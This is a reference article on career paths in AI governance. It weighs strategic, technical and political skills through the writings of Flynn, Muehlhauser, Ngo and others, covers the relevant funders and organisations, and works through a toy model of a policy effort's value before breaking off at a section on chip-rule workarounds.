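# Skills and Career Paths for AI Governance: Technical Expertise, Strategic Thinking and Political Experience

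## What AI governance work involves and which skills are in dispute

AI governance means the norms, laws, policies, politics and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the work of shaping them. People in the field write export rules for computer chips, test new AI models for dangerous abilities, brief legislators, draft AI companies' safety policies, and try to work out what good rules would look like. The field is young (one of its first research groups started at Yale in 2016), and advisers disagree about which skills newcomers should develop. Some emphasize broad strategic thinking, others specialist technical knowledge, and others political experience and relationships. Still others say it depends on the job and the person.

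Much of this argument has taken place within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and since 2017 they have argued publicly about which careers would help prevent one.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a working definition of the field in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He defines it as the "norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions (not just governments)", local and global, "that will affect social outcomes from the development and deployment of AI systems". "Longtermist" in the title refers to the part of this work motivated by concern for the very long-run future.

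That wording also covers jobs that have little to do with the dispute. Many companies now hire "AI governance" managers to make sure the firm's own use of AI complies with privacy law, discrimination law and internal policy. This work calls for a compliance officer's skills. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for funding applications that closed in January 2026, excluded governance work unlikely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks, but invited proposals on how the leading AI developers should behave, for instance on incident reporting and outside audits. So the field includes company staff who help decide when a developer should hold back a dangerous model, but mostly excludes those who check a bank's chatbot against consumer law.

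### Kinds of work

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Carrick Flynn, 2017) divides the work into strategy research, policy implementation and operations. Flynn, who was then managing the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has since marked the post "No longer endorsed", but the distinctions are still useful. Strategy research is the study of how humanity can best get through the arrival of advanced AI, including the political, economic, military and ethical sides. Policy implementation means acting on that research through lobbying, communications, allocating funds, and jobs in government, companies and charities. Operations means building and running the organisations that do the other two.

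Flynn singled out one type of strategy research and coined a name for it, disentanglement research. It consists of clarifying questions whose concepts and methods nobody has yet defined. Ben Garfinkel, who now directs the research centre GovAI, contributed to the post the example of mapping the courses AI development might plausibly take and working out what each would mean for policy. Flynn thought a shortage of people who could do this was holding up most of the other work.

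Jade Leung, commenting on a draft, pointed out that Flynn's categories left out a step. After a strategy is chosen and before anyone builds alliances for it, somebody has to research which policy mechanisms could carry it out. Flynn included the comment in an endnote but didn't change the categories.

Sam Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022) arranges AI governance work in a sequence. Strategy researchers look for high-level goals, and tactics researchers look for plans to reach them. Policy developers turn a plan into a specific request in language an official could use, and advocates work out who should make the request, to whom and when. Civil servants or company staff then carry out the policy. Clarke added that the later stages also inform the earlier ones, because researchers need to know what is politically feasible. Here, "policy development" means turning a broad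 goal into a concrete proposal, and "implementation" means everything from advocacy to enforcement.

American controls on AI chips show how different these jobs are. Deciding whether to slow a rival country's access to computing power is strategy, while deciding which chips to restrict is policy development. In October 2022 the US government set the limit by performance. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, within months Nvidia was selling Chinese buyers a new chip with the same basic design as the restricted one, but with a single specification changed to bring it just below the threshold. Implementation includes getting the rule adopted, staffing the office that enforces it, and closing loopholes. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close another loophole, which let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud.

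The chip case also shows why funders now recognise technical AI governance as a separate category. Coefficient Giving uses the term for technical mechanisms that make governance measures more effective or feasible, and for answers to technical questions that can inform decisions. The category includes model testing and the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

People do this work in four main kinds of workplace. Governments employ them as legislative staff, civil servants and political appointees. In the US, the Department of Commerce is important because it houses the chip-control office and the main technical standards body. Think tanks study policy problems and brief officials. The leading AI companies have internal teams for security, model testing and policy. Outside auditors, such as the non-profit METR, check what a model can do before its developer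 releases it, or whether a company has kept to its rules.

### The organisations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, the oldest of the organizations that matter here, at Oxford in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it said it had helped start ideas including effective altruism and AI governance.

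Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside the institute in 2018, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. It produces research and trains people for the field. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, and 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships. By comparison, Clarke had guessed at the start of 2022 that only about 60 people worldwide were working on AI governance out of concern for the very long term.

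80,000 Hours gives career advice, and its guides probably shape more decisions about careers in AI governance than any other source. Its newsletter has over 500,000 subscribers, according to its own *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026).

The main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It says it has funded AI safety since 2015 and has helped its founding donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give over $4 billion to all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

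The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, pays technology experts to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington for up to two years. Applicants for the 2027 fellowship need knowledge of a technology but don't need policy experience, according to Horizon's call in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Before the placement starts, Horizon trains fellows in how the federal government works and in skills such as memo writing. By its own count, over 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

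These bodies are connected. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's initial funder, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, and 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving as its main funder. Muehlhauser, Dafoe, Garfinkel and Leung all commented on drafts of Flynn's post. Agreement within this circle about which skills matter is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be.

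The link to effective altruism is also a political liability. A critical Washington Examiner article sums up the complaint against Horizon in its headline, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A source close to the institute told the paper that fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls, and that some are sceptical of both. By September 2026, the Trump administration was attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Contacts that help a person get started in this field may therefore count against them in some government offices.

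### Three kinds of skill, and three kinds of generalist

Strategic skill is the ability to work out, across many fields, which goals are worth pursuing. A licensing rule or a treaty is what Muehlhauser calls an intermediate goal, one that people pursue only because it should make a good final outcome more likely. Strategic clarity means knowing which intermediate goals would do that, and it is hard to achieve. Muehlhauser reported that veterans of the field could not agree even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer.

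Specialist skill is working knowledge of a particular subject. Flynn's 2017 list of wanted expertise included Chinese politics, international relations, diplomacy, forecasting, economics and law, but not chips, computer security or model testing. The debate is now about those three subjects. 80,000 Hours now describes a technical specialist as someone who can make sense of machine learning research, hardware supply chains or reports on what a model can do, and then explain them to non-specialists.

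Political skill means knowing how an institution makes decisions and having the trust of the people in it. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, treats these as separate abilities. Institutional knowledge covers which agency does what, who the key staff are and what could pass at a given moment. Relationship-building matters because politicians don't have time to master every issue and rely on people they trust, often in informal conversation. The guide also lists subject expertise as a skill, but not strategic judgement. Coefficient Giving said it assessed applicants for its governance grants on strategic judgement, among other things. The two lists don't contradict each other, since the first describes government staff and the second describes people who would lead their own projects, but each gives only a partial view of the field.

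The word "generalist" causes more confusion than any of these. It can mean a strategy researcher who draws on economics, military history and computer science to work out what to aim for. Flynn regarded the talent for this work as rare, hard to spot in advance and not strongly correlated with other abilities.

It can also mean an all-round organiser who hires, budgets, plans events and keeps a small institute running. A good organiser doesn't need a view on whether a treaty would help. Flynn classed this work as operations and wanted both experienced managers and recent graduates with "proven hustle".

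In government, "generalist" usually means an official who is not a specialist. 80,000 Hours writes that most decision makers are "smart generalists, not specialists". In Congress, for example, Irwin (2026) found in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that apparently no member of the House had a personal staffer working only on AI. Moran, a Republican, explained that other offices have someone who covers several subjects and handles AI when it comes up.

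A claim such as "the field needs generalists" can be true of one of these groups and false of the others. Most officials are non-specialists, but that is not evidence that strategy researchers are in demand. If anything, it suggests that officials need specialists to advise them. "Strategic generalist" is a clearer name than "generalist" for someone whose main skill is choosing goals.

### Career capital and bottlenecks

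Career capital is the stock of skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that makes a person's later work more effective. It takes years to build, so anyone choosing between a machine learning degree and a junior job in Congress has to guess what will be useful when they finish. Muehlhauser advised people to give career capital extra weight because the field had so little agreement on goals. The aim was to be credible and well placed by "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people might make the most consequential decisions about AI. Muehlhauser thought this period, if it came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

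A bottleneck is the scarce input that limits progress, so adding more of anything else helps little. Flynn compared it to a building site where the framers have to wait for the foundation. People in the field have named very different bottlenecks. In 2017, Flynn thought the main one was tangled research questions. In 2021, Muehlhauser named three: too few people who shared longtermist concerns, too little strategic clarity, and the difficulty of carving out research projects that outsiders could do. 80,000 Hours now holds that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck in government than good ideas, and Coefficient Giving says that its own staff time is what mainly limits its growth. These answers differ partly because they span nine years and partly because the writers have different roles.

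### A simple model

A toy model helps to keep the three skills apart. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and not a finding from the literature. Suppose someone spends several years promoting a policy. The value of the effort is:

value = reach × workability × (pG − (1 − p)L)

Reach is the chance that the effort gets the policy adopted when it would otherwise have failed. Workability is the share of the intended effect that remains once the policy is written and enforced. The bracketed term measures direction, where p is the chance that the policy is a good idea, G is the gain if it is, and L is the loss if it isn't. Roughly, strategic skill raises p, technical skill raises workability, and political skill raises reach.

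In the starting case, reach is 0.1, workability is 0.5, p is 0.6, and G and L are both 100. The bracket is 60 − 40 = 20, so the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1. The table shows the result of improving one factor at a time, first from this starting point and then from a policy that is much more likely to be right.

| Change | Starting from p = 0.6 | Starting from p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
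| Raise p by 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| Raise workability from 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Double reach from 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 | 8 |

The best skill to add depends on which factor is weak. At p = 0.6 the possible gain and the possible loss nearly cancel, so raising confidence about direction by 0.1 adds as much value as doubling reach. At p = 0.9 the same increase in p adds only a quarter to the value, while doubling reach still doubles it. Workability looks unimportant in both columns only because it starts from a middle level. If companies could easily design around a rule, so that workability was 0.1, raising it by 0.1 would double the value.

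With gains and losses of equal size, the bracket turns negative once p drops below 0.5. At p = 0.4 the starting value is −1, and doubling reach makes it −2, just as an effective lobbyist for a bad policy does more harm than an ineffective one. If the possible loss is three times the possible gain, p has to exceed 0.75 for the effort to be worth making.

The model omits how much work it takes to improve each factor. Nobody knows how many years of research it would take to raise p by 0.1, or whether research can do it. The model also treats the factors as separate, but a negotiator may win votes by weakening the text, and Muehlhauser recommends that would-be strategists first work in a government or a leading AI company. Finally, it treats one person as the whole effort. In a team, each member's comparative advantage (the job they can do while giving up less other useful work than their teammates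 would) may matter more than any ranking of skills.

The formula also understates the harm that bad drafting can do. Its lowest value for workability is zero, which fits Clarke's example of a regulation that a subtle loophole makes useless. But a badly written rule can be worse than no rule even when its aim is sound, for instance if it persuades the public that a danger is under control when it isn't.

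Also, p changes over time. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the 2016 and 2018 US laws on the opioid epidemic, which had broad public support and some good provisions. Congress aimed them mainly at prescriptions, but illegally made fentanyl then drove the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022.

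## The case for broad strategic thinking

Technical knowledge and political contacts are only as useful as the policies they serve, and people in AI governance often can't tell a helpful policy from a harmful one. Strategic generalists are useful because they raise the chance that a policy is a good idea, which is p in the simple model above.

Carrick Flynn argued for this view in September 2017, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. The argument has four premises:

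1. The central questions about advanced AI are so poorly defined that ordinary research methods don't yet work on them.
2. Acting on a wrong answer can do harm that is hard to reverse.
3. Progress on these questions would open up work for many other people.
4. Very few people can make that progress.

Flynn therefore advised anyone with a record of success at disentanglement research to get in touch at once, even if they were reluctant to pause their current work. Most other people, including very talented ones, would have to build career capital, move into influential positions and wait until the direction was clear.

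Flynn gives no reason on the post for marking it "No longer endorsed". A reader who asked for an update three years later got no reply there. The Brookings author page *Carrick Flynn* lists later jobs at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), but doesn't explain the change. Flynn may have given up one premise, all of them, or only the practical advice.

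### Undefined questions

Flynn's open questions included how arms races work, how openly researchers should publish, and whether one project or several would end up with the most advanced AI. Doubt about these made ordinary policy questions hard to answer too. Flynn thought it unclear whether governments should spend more on AI research, set up a national AI laboratory, or make developers strictly liable for accidents, even if they had been careful.

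Familiar rules of thumb were unreliable. Flynn had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that competition law and public attention to AI's dangers might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might be good. Nobody held these views firmly, and Flynn found them very counterintuitive, but if such arguments couldn't be dismissed quickly, a campaigner's instincts were of little use in judging policies.

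Ben Garfinkel's example shows what disentanglement would involve. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the Industrial Revolution, or it might jump from roughly the systems of 2017 to systems that outdo humans at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought a path unlike either was more likely. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, three early writers on the subject, had each described a different future and struggled to explain their views to one another. Many basic terms, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), were too vague to help. A good classification of scenarios would let people say which scenarios a policy would help in. Without one, two officials can argue about a licensing rule and not notice that they are imagining different futures.

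Jade Leung said a finished piece of such research might be a model of one part of the problem, showing its components and how they affect one another. It might also be an analysis of the pressures on a particular group of actors, or a breakdown of one future scenario into hypotheses that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Someone replying in the comments compared the work to very good analytic philosophy, and gave Thomas Schelling's writing on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's on economics as examples. Coase, for example, asked why firms exist when people could in principle buy everything they need on markets, which few economists had thought to ask.

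Some of Flynn's reviewers accepted that this type of research exists but doubted that it was central. They disagreed about how many concrete, well-defined questions remained and how much answering them would help. This matters a lot for careers because, if many such questions remain, economists, lawyers and engineers can make progress with the methods they already have, and the field depends much less on a rare talent.

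A commenter with experience of the medical establishment had a different doubt. AI strategy depends on how governments, companies and academic communities behave, and the commenter suspected that people learn this from the inside, not by theorising. The commenter argued that ten smart effective altruists asked for a tidy set of hypotheses about medicine would produce nonsense that someone with years of experience could refute in minutes. The commenter concluded that the field needs people who have worked at a high level in the relevant institutions. Since such people are hard to find, newcomers should work in or with those institutions in the meantime.

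This objection is strong against an analysis of how a ministry or a company will react to pressure. It is weaker against Garfinkel's question, since nobody has experience of a world with superhuman AI. But answering the policy half of that question (what each scenario means for governments) still calls for knowledge of how governments work.

Flynn's position allowed for some of this. Besides subject knowledge, such as Chinese politics and forecasting, Flynn asked for experience of working at a high level in policy, diplomacy or defence, which is what the commenter wanted. Both thought insiders were needed, but they disagreed about how to rank insider experience against conceptual work. Flynn put the conceptual work first because its results would determine what everyone else should study.

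### The cost of acting early and the cost of waiting

Flynn's second premise rests on path dependence, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. People who recently lobbied for a law will find it hard to pass one that does the opposite, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Flynn reported a wide consensus in the community against proposing concrete policies too soon, and thought only three or four recommendations to governments were safe: fund safety research, commit to a principle of using AI for the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, pay for joint research projects in neutral countries.

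Miles Brundage, who commented on a draft, saw a problem with even this short list. He pointed out that people "know" arms races are probably bad but don't know the best way to avoid them. A big new international project could leak information and make the issue more political. Governments might do better to subsidise existing developers that agreed to inspections, but this would also have drawbacks. People may therefore agree on an aim and still not have a policy.

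*A case for strategy research* (2019), by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, turns the argument for caution into a general theory. It concerns existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future, and defines strategy research as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. In its account, a community settles its values, then its strategy, then its tactics, and then acts. People who skip the strategy stage still follow a strategy, but an unexamined one, such as "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that". Someone acting on that model might approach the wrong officials, or approach the right ones badly, and make governments less likely to take the risk seriously. The paper argues that strategy research is less likely to do direct harm because its advice is general and leaves more chances to catch a mistake before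 anyone acts on it.

They also offered a model of when to move on, in which the total value of research at each stage follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first, because the field has no structure and people may still be unsure of their values. It speeds up once each good study suggests several more. It slows again when researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable, and by then research at the next stage down is worth more. Their rule was therefore to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information", which they thought meant strategy in 2019.

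The model is a hypothesis without data to support it. It is also hard to apply, because the curve is flat at both ends. If strategy research is making little progress, the field may be at the beginning, where persistence will bring results, or at the end, where it won't, and the two look alike to people in the field. The authors also had a stake in the answer, since they wrote for Convergence, an organisation founded to do strategy research.

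Other people can act while researchers are still thinking. Replying to Flynn, the commenter klevanoff argued that if AI strategists did not act, the result would be "the implementation of less considered policy" rather than no policy. China had released a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and Washington think tanks were hiring. Early involvement also affects later influence, because people gain standing by making recommendations early and lose it by staying silent. Early proposals draw criticism that improves them, and people can learn from small, reversible mistakes made early with less harm than from large ones made late. Another commenter doubted that the bottleneck would ever clear and suggested that it might be better to start, watch the results and adjust.

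Flynn and klevanoff agreed that people should seek influential positions, but disagreed about whether anyone can become influential without recommending something. Flynn hoped to build a large group of well-placed people who could mobilise once the direction was clear. But a congressional aide or think tank researcher who declines to take a stance for several years probably won't be well placed by the end.

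Which of them was right depends on the policy. If a government is going to legislate anyway, a careful person who stays out doesn't prevent a mistake, and may allow a worse one. If nobody else is pushing an idea, waiting does much less harm and Flynn's caution makes more sense. As governments have become more active, more of the important questions fall into the first group. The US, for example, imposed chip controls in October 2022 before anyone had finished disentangling the issues.

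Rozendal and colleagues accepted most of this in principle. They said their case would be weaker if advanced AI were likely to come soon, if good strategic ideas already existed and only lacked people willing and able to act on them, or if others were about to take steps that would be hard to reverse. In 2019, they thought the timing of advanced AI was too uncertain to act as if little time remained.

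### A rare skill that is hard to spot

The third premise is Flynn's expectation that a good piece of disentanglement would create work for "dozens or hundreds" of other researchers and implementers. That leverage would justify giving priority to a few strategists even if most of them failed.

The fourth premise makes that hard to act on. Flynn compared the skill to an aptitude for mathematics or languages, but couldn't say what makes people good at it. The only reliable sign that someone would succeed was that they had already succeeded. The skill was easy to recognise afterwards. Flynn could appreciate the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work as one appreciates a great novel, but had tried and failed to do similar work.

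One commenter complained that Flynn had told readers they almost certainly lacked the skill, then invited them to test themselves on a problem of their own choosing, which few would do. The commenter proposed a short essay test on a deliberately vague question. If good work is easy to recognise, an assessor could reject most entries within a paragraph or two and spend time on the rest. Another commenter had searched the Future of Humanity Institute's website for "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three finished examples. A third noted that the psychologist Philip Tetlock separates generating questions from answering them, and has mainly studied answering them.

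These complaints don't show that the skill is imaginary. People recruit novelists and mathematicians by looking at what they have already produced, without concluding that talent in those fields doesn't exist. But the complaints do weaken the argument as career advice, because a field can badly need strategists even if almost everyone who reads about that need would do better at something else. The sensible response is to test one's ability by spending a few weeks on one question and showing the result to people who know the subject. That risks far less than spending several years preparing to be a strategist.

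### What the research had achieved by 2021

*A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, which Luke Muehlhauser published four years after Flynn's post, is the most informative account of how the search for direction was going. Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's grantmaker for the field, explained why the funder couldn't spend money as fast as it wanted to.

His first bottleneck was a shortage of people. He estimated that a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and that far fewer of them had the interests and experience to work on AI governance. Most of his grants therefore went to people who, as far as he knew, didn't share that outlook.

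The second was strategic clarity. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with other veterans of the field, and found very little consensus on which would do more good than harm. They also disagreed about the most likely routes to catastrophe, and about whether anyone could reliably give human values to a superhuman system built with current methods. Agreement may have declined over the previous few years, perhaps because there were more veterans and so more opinions. He thought the problem was worse in AI governance than in pandemic preparedness, which Open Philanthropy also funded. He didn't require consensus before making grants, but he took its absence as a sign that the questions were hard to settle with evidence.

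The third bottleneck was that the work was difficult to hand to outsiders. One of Flynn's commenters had asked why effective altruists didn't simply gather ideas from outside experts. Muehlhauser's experience suggests one reason is that how people tackle a question depends on which outcomes they care about.

The bottlenecks reinforce each other. Muehlhauser could have funded anyone who pursued clear goals effectively, longtermist or not, but the goals were unclear, so he needed people he could trust to work them out, and there were few. This supports Flynn's third premise, since a lack of direction was holding back funding as well as researchers.

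The same post also contains the strongest evidence against relying on more strategy research. Muehlhauser said that several people, including him, had tried for years to provide clarity, but he saw only small gains, and it wasn't clear that the field understood its situation much better than it had a few years before. Strategy research has to be probably correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to guide action, and he thought it very hard to achieve all three.

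One commenter, who had helped governments make long-term decisions, was surprised that, in their experience, hardly anyone had made a serious attempt at broad strategic thinking about AI governance. They had expected to see lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises and efforts to build consensus, but had found very little of that in public. It had also seemed fairly easy to them to pick a reasonable goal, such as making sure that key decision makers are well equipped when a crisis comes, and to derive policies from it, including clear lines of responsibility for AI in military procurement.

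Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic. Veterans disagreed even about whether making governments better informed would help. Some doubters thought it would be harmful, and others thought it wouldn't matter much.

That exchange leaves open whether the questions are too hard for anyone or the community used poor methods, with too little practice in the planning tools that governments and other industries use. Private papers can't settle this, because outsiders can't examine them. But four years of unconvincing results are at least some evidence against Flynn's hope that progress would "open up the floodgates" for practical work.

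A commenter called Max had predicted something similar in 2019, in reply to Rozendal and colleagues. Max thought many important considerations remained undiscovered, but that this type of research had already found nearly all the ones it reliably could. Max said Rozendal and colleagues could prove this wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Muehlhauser's report two years later covered only AI, but it was closer to Max's prediction than to theirs.

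The research that Muehlhauser did find informative included forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, OpenAI's studies of how performance improves with more computing power, CSET's work on the semiconductor supply chain, and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson's book and some of the forecasts are broad speculation of the sort Flynn had in mind. The supply chain work applies specialist knowledge to a strategic question, and the OpenAI papers are technical research.

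Muehlhauser advises would-be strategists, in most cases, to study many relevant topics, discuss the issues in depth with veterans, and work in a key government or a leading AI company, ideally both, to learn what such organisations can and can't do. Alternatively, they could work on a narrow question that someone with that background has already identified as important. This largely agrees with the commenter who doubted outsiders' theories about medicine. Muehlhauser sees broad strategic thinking more often as work to do after gaining experience than as a first job.

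### Clearer goals, or goals that events made clearer

In late 2022 Open Philanthropy commissioned the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* from Rethink Priorities, a think tank. Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and what overall plan they thought could get humanity safely through the development of advanced AI.

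A few months later, Muehlhauser (2023) published goals of his own in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He had earlier complained that it was difficult to know what to aim for, but now wrote, "Much has changed since then". He favoured licences for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, stricter information security, testing by independent auditors and compulsory reporting of some incidents. He also had tentative answers to two questions that Flynn had left open in 2017. He wanted clearer liability for AI developers, though not necessarily strict liability, and he weakly expected general government funding for AI research to do more harm than good.

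Muehlhauser's opinion on funding had reversed within a year. He had weakly favoured research funding and subsidies for chip manufacturing, until recent analyses persuaded him that they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. This is good evidence for the strategists' case, because research changed his view of whether a popular policy was beneficial at all. But the change settled little, since he said more analysis could change his mind back. Muehlhauser, who then sat on the board of the AI developer Anthropic, also warned that any of his 12 ideas could turn out to be harmful on balance, and that many experts opposed each one.

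There was more agreement about what companies should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) collected survey answers from 51 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups. They found overwhelming support for many practices, including assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders audit models. So the lack of consensus that Muehlhauser described in 2021 didn't extend to everything, though people who support audits can still disagree about whether AI progress should be faster or slower.

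It is hard to say how much of the new clarity came from strategy research. In 2021 Muehlhauser expected clarity to come partly from research and partly from "just seeing how things play out in the world", and by April 2023 much had happened, including the release of ChatGPT. If clarity comes mostly from watching events, Flynn was right that direction would become clearer with time but wrong about who would clarify it, and experience in the right institutions looks more valuable than another attempt at theory.

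Choosing a direction is still difficult. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how AI may develop. Its *Early US policy priorities for AGI* reports that some proposals look great at first, but that when the group traced their consequences through a scenario, it became hard to tell whether they would help or hinder. Garfinkel proposed a similar exercise in 2017.

Others look for policies that would be tolerable either way. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, starts from uncertainty about whether pacing AI development would do more good than harm. Each recommendation had to meet five criteria. It should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and have few downsides even if the feared risks never appear. It should not systematically disadvantage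 cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

This approach answers part of Flynn's second premise, because it lets people act without agreeing on what the future will look like. But it still requires strategic judgement. For example, whether a testing rule would put cautious companies at a disadvantage depends on how their rivals and foreign governments respond.

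Some researchers, including those at Forethought, still work on the broadest questions. A supporter quoted on the group's website calls its niche neglected and crucially important, though a supporter is likely to think so. In November 2026, the group's newsletter, *ForeWord*, carried a discussion of whether the US could use its dominance in rocket launches to lock rivals out of space, and how that might shape a bargain with China. The discussion covered launch capacity, missile interceptors, ground-based lasers and nuclear deterrence. Strategists working on such a subject need either a lot of specialist knowledge or specialists to check their work.

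### A movement with influence

By the time Richard Ngo spoke at an effective altruism conference in Boston, shortly before the US election of November 2024, waiting was no longer a realistic choice for the movement as a whole. Ngo, an AI researcher with a background in philosophy, divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the basic ideas. In the second, they founded organisations and backed risky projects in the hope of a few huge successes. In the third, which included ChatGPT and the first government AI safety institutes, their actions began to affect national and international affairs.

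Ngo argued that this changes which risks are worth taking. If a start-up fails, the damage mostly ends when it goes bust. A group that shapes AI regulation can do enormous good or harm, so it has to make sure its effect is positive as well as large. Flynn had asked people to find the right direction before acting, while Ngo was addressing people who were already acting.

Ngo also wanted a different kind of thinking than Flynn did, one that took in the big picture, started from first principles and drew on history where possible. Ngo thought effective altruists were good at quantitative analysis and at imagining the distant future, but neglected the politics of the next 20 years. One of Ngo's models was Dominic Cummings, a leader of the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. Ngo said that, whatever one thought of the result, Cummings had considered the cultural forces that shape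 nations while others argued about economics.

Ngo offered a rough theory as an example, in which technology is giving very talented individuals more power while bureaucracy is also growing. People who fear the first trend see AI mainly as a source of anarchy and want central control. They worry, for instance, that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. People who fear the second trend worry that AI will concentrate power, and they want power spread out. Ngo expected the dispute to harden along party lines, and concluded that AI regulation needs strong checks and balances that both sides can trust. This matters in practice because a specialist might design an effective licensing agency without considering what a hostile government could do with it.

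Ngo used environmentalism to show what failure looks like, arguing that environmentalists had "caused climate change" by blocking nuclear power. Environmental review laws had become an obstacle to clean energy. Campaigners had opposed golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and fears of overpopulation had led to terrible policies in poor countries. An AI safety movement might do comparable damage if its rules blocked useful safety techniques, or if it centralised control over AI and so made a takeover easier. Ngo asked listeners to discount the strength of these claims by about a fifth.

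Readers of the transcript thought that discount too small. They pointed out that environmentalists aren't solely to blame for nuclear power's decline, because nuclear plants are expensive and slow to pay for themselves, and fossil fuel companies spread disinformation to protect their position. The list of harms also left out the movement's success in reducing air and water pollution, and Ngo had misnamed the main US law. Ngo accepted the correction to the law's name and agreed that "caused" without any qualification was sloppy, but defended the harsh tone, arguing that people already knew about each failure but treated them as separate accidents.

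One of the critics agreed that environmentalism had done more unintended harm than most people realise and that other movements could do the same. The analogy supports this, but it gives less support to the idea that broader thinkers would have prevented the harm. The disputes over golden rice and nuclear safety turned largely on technical facts, so good specialists might have corrected the campaigners at least as well as historians. Ngo also chose a movement that illustrates the danger. Learning how often influential movements go wrong, and which skills protect them, would require looking at many movements, including successful ones.

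The talk also included an example of broad thinking going wrong. Ngo said that the US economy had grown much faster than Europe's over about 20 years, and that this was basically because of regulation. A reader pointed out that the US population had grown by about 20% between 2000 and 2022, compared with about 5% for the EU. If the American population had grown only as fast as Europe's, with output per person unchanged, the 55% growth on Ngo's slide would have been about 36%, close to Europe's 35%. Population growth therefore explained nearly the whole gap, which the reader showed with one line of arithmetic. Flynn's commenter had warned of a similar problem with outsiders theorising about medicine.

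Ngo had told the audience that the theory went far beyond Ngo's expertise, and had asked people to improve on it. Strategists need that kind of criticism more than most professionals do because, as Rozendal and colleagues noted, groups trying to prevent a catastrophe have no signal like a company's profits to show whether their strategy is working. Ngo planned to pay bounties of roughly $2,000 to $5,000 each for good answers to questions about what the movement could have done better. One reader worried that this would mostly pay people to agree with Ngo, and suggested rewarding investigations that changed the minds of people who disagreed. Ngo called the complaint fair and said it was roughly why the bounties hadn't yet gone out.

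## The case for specialist technical knowledge

A government can pick the right goal, win the votes for it and still achieve little if the rule it writes doesn't work as intended. AI policy is prone to this because so much of it depends on technical details, such as how to measure a chip's power or what a safety test can detect. Few people in policy know enough to get those details right, so one more person who does can make a big difference. In the simple model above, technical specialists mainly raise workability.

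80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy* put this argument to technical readers in 2024. The organisation thought that these readers underrated what they could do in policy, and that its own enthusiasm for technical safety research had sometimes made research look like the main way to help. In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours goes further and says there are far more open roles than qualified people. It cites conversations with experts but no vacancy figures, so the size of the shortage is uncertain.

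*Techies Wanted*, an essay for the same audience, describes the problem from the policy side. In his executive order on AI, President Biden told agencies to produce guidelines and benchmarks for testing dangerous capabilities, but didn't specify what these should contain. Some influential policymakers didn't know what "open sourcing" a model means, or that AI companies were trying to build agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. One hadn't realised that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model by training it a little more, takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training, and came to favour restricting the release of some models after learning this. The story is second-hand, but if it's true, technical knowledge can change which policies people support, as well as help them make those policies workable.

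### How Nvidia designed around the 2022 chip rule

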